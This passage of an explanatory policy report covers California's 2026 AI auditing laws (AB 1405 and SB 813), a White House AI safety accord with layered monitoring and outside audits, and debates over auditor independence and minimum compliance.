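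These rules would have affected some of Bak-Coleman's cases if the work had counted as a covered audit. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to end those talks or leave the project. Tom Cunningham, who joined METR from OpenAI, could probably have stayed, because an economist is unlikely to have been responsible for OpenAI's safety controls. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a company within a year of auditing it, but the final law lets them accept an offer the day after they finish.

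The auditor gives the company a report, which must cover the audit's scope, results, evidence and limits, how to fix any faults, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. CalMatters' summary of the law mentions no duty to publish the report, so the public may learn that a company has had an audit without learning what the auditor found. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting records for at least ten years, so these should be available if the state investigates.

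The most important part of AB 1405 is the agency's power to investigate. Any person can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and if the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Until now, an AI auditor could keep working after losing a certificate, but after 2028 an auditor whom the agency removes will lose the right to sell covered audits in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

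Accountants in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy are exempt from some of the reporting and independence requirements, and that board investigates complaints against them. This isn't necessarily a lower standard, since accountants already have detailed independence rules and can lose their licences. But it gives them an advantage over machine-learning researchers competing for the same work, who have to adapt to new rules.

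### Independent verification organisations

The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the agency designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether they employ enough technical experts, manage their conflicts of interest, and remain free of control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity or competence.

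A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different assessor the next year, which was the pressure that mattered in Gujarat and in credit rating. The legislature seems to have relied on the agency to notice when an assessor has become too lenient. The annual reports will help somewhat, because they must describe changes in funding that bear on independence.

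The organisations can black out trade secrets and security details in those reports, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. The rule is sensible and would also suit the heavily redacted reports from inside AI companies.

SB 813 was much more ambitious when State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. Under the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies for three years at a time to certify models and to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding body.

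A later version replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for companies that went well beyond it. The final text includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. The Government Operations Agency, a general administrative department, must now identify existing standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

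Under the final law, an audit under an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also count against a company that ignored what the auditor told it, so a developer with doubts about its own controls might prefer not to have one. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

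OpenAI backed both of California's AI auditing measures, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while asking Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the measures because it feared that California would end up with its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

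Other statutes may create demand for auditors. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, signed a day later, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits. MLex (2026) quoted Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and regards the two California laws as groundwork for later requirements.

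Illinois's SB 315 would require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This would give auditors steady work, but it wouldn't protect them from pressure from their clients, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that brought forward California's deadlines. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its requirements for verification organisations. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The later date fits better with Mondaq's statement that the order moved the deadlines up by about a year.

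The order also asked a group of national experts to advise on stronger measures. These include stationing verification organisations inside frontier companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have so far done only voluntarily; having those organisations check safety frameworks and risk assessments; and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The recommendations were due on 16 November. There was no sign of a public report by early December, but the order asked the experts to advise the governor's office, so they may have met the deadline privately.

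### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord three weeks after California's laws. Under its four layers of control, a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Mascellino describes the Accord as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

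The layers resemble those that Sarbanes-Oxley imposed on listed companies, where an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a committee of directors all watch the managers. But the Accord has nothing like the accounting Board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves.

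The outside auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a weak control works as the company intended. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

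Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, argued in Fortune that the Accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helped to design a developer's controls, then agreed to a narrow scope and issued a favourable report, which customers might read as approval of the whole system.

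Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of assessors' work. She states in her article that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would send it customers and keep out some cheaper competitors. Schellman also certified the management system of Anthropic, one of the Accord's signatories. Her criticism is still accurate, because the Accord's text leaves these matters open. She also concedes that experience of auditing controls doesn't qualify anyone to judge how a model behaves, which a purely self-interested certifier might not admit.

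### Minimum compliance

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology warn that legally requiring assessments can make them worse. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that companies that commission an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the least they can, and that assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. The centre's September article adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

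Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, takes the opposite view. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models as a performance for the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. She and O'Shaughnessy may be thinking of different requirements. Local Law 144 requires a fixed calculation and a web page, and hardly anyone checks for either, which supports his fear. The accounting Board's inspectors check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and the studies of their work support her hope. But O'Shaughnessy's point about cooperation applies even to a well-enforced rule. METR received more from Anthropic than it had expected, in an assessment that no law required. A company's lawyers might have handed over less to an auditor with statutory powers.

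When the state licenses several private verifiers and developers choose among them, the main worry is competition between verifiers. Keller Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* responds to a plan from Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, that would give developers who opt in some protection from lawsuits. Scholl expects verifiers to meet the government's minimum and then compete on speed and price. California dropped the legal protection, so its developers have less to gain from an easy verifier than they would under Fathom's plan, though they will still be able to choose one.

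Scholl also doubts that governments will punish large auditors severely enough. The auditors of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a $745,000 fine. After Andersen's clients left and it collapsed, regulators became reluctant to let another giant accounting firm fail, because so few would remain.

California's agency could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If only two or three organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, striking one off would leave the state with only one or two, and the organisations would know that. The accounting Board can ban a single partner and let the firm carry on. Giving the agency a similar power over individual evaluators would make its threats more credible.
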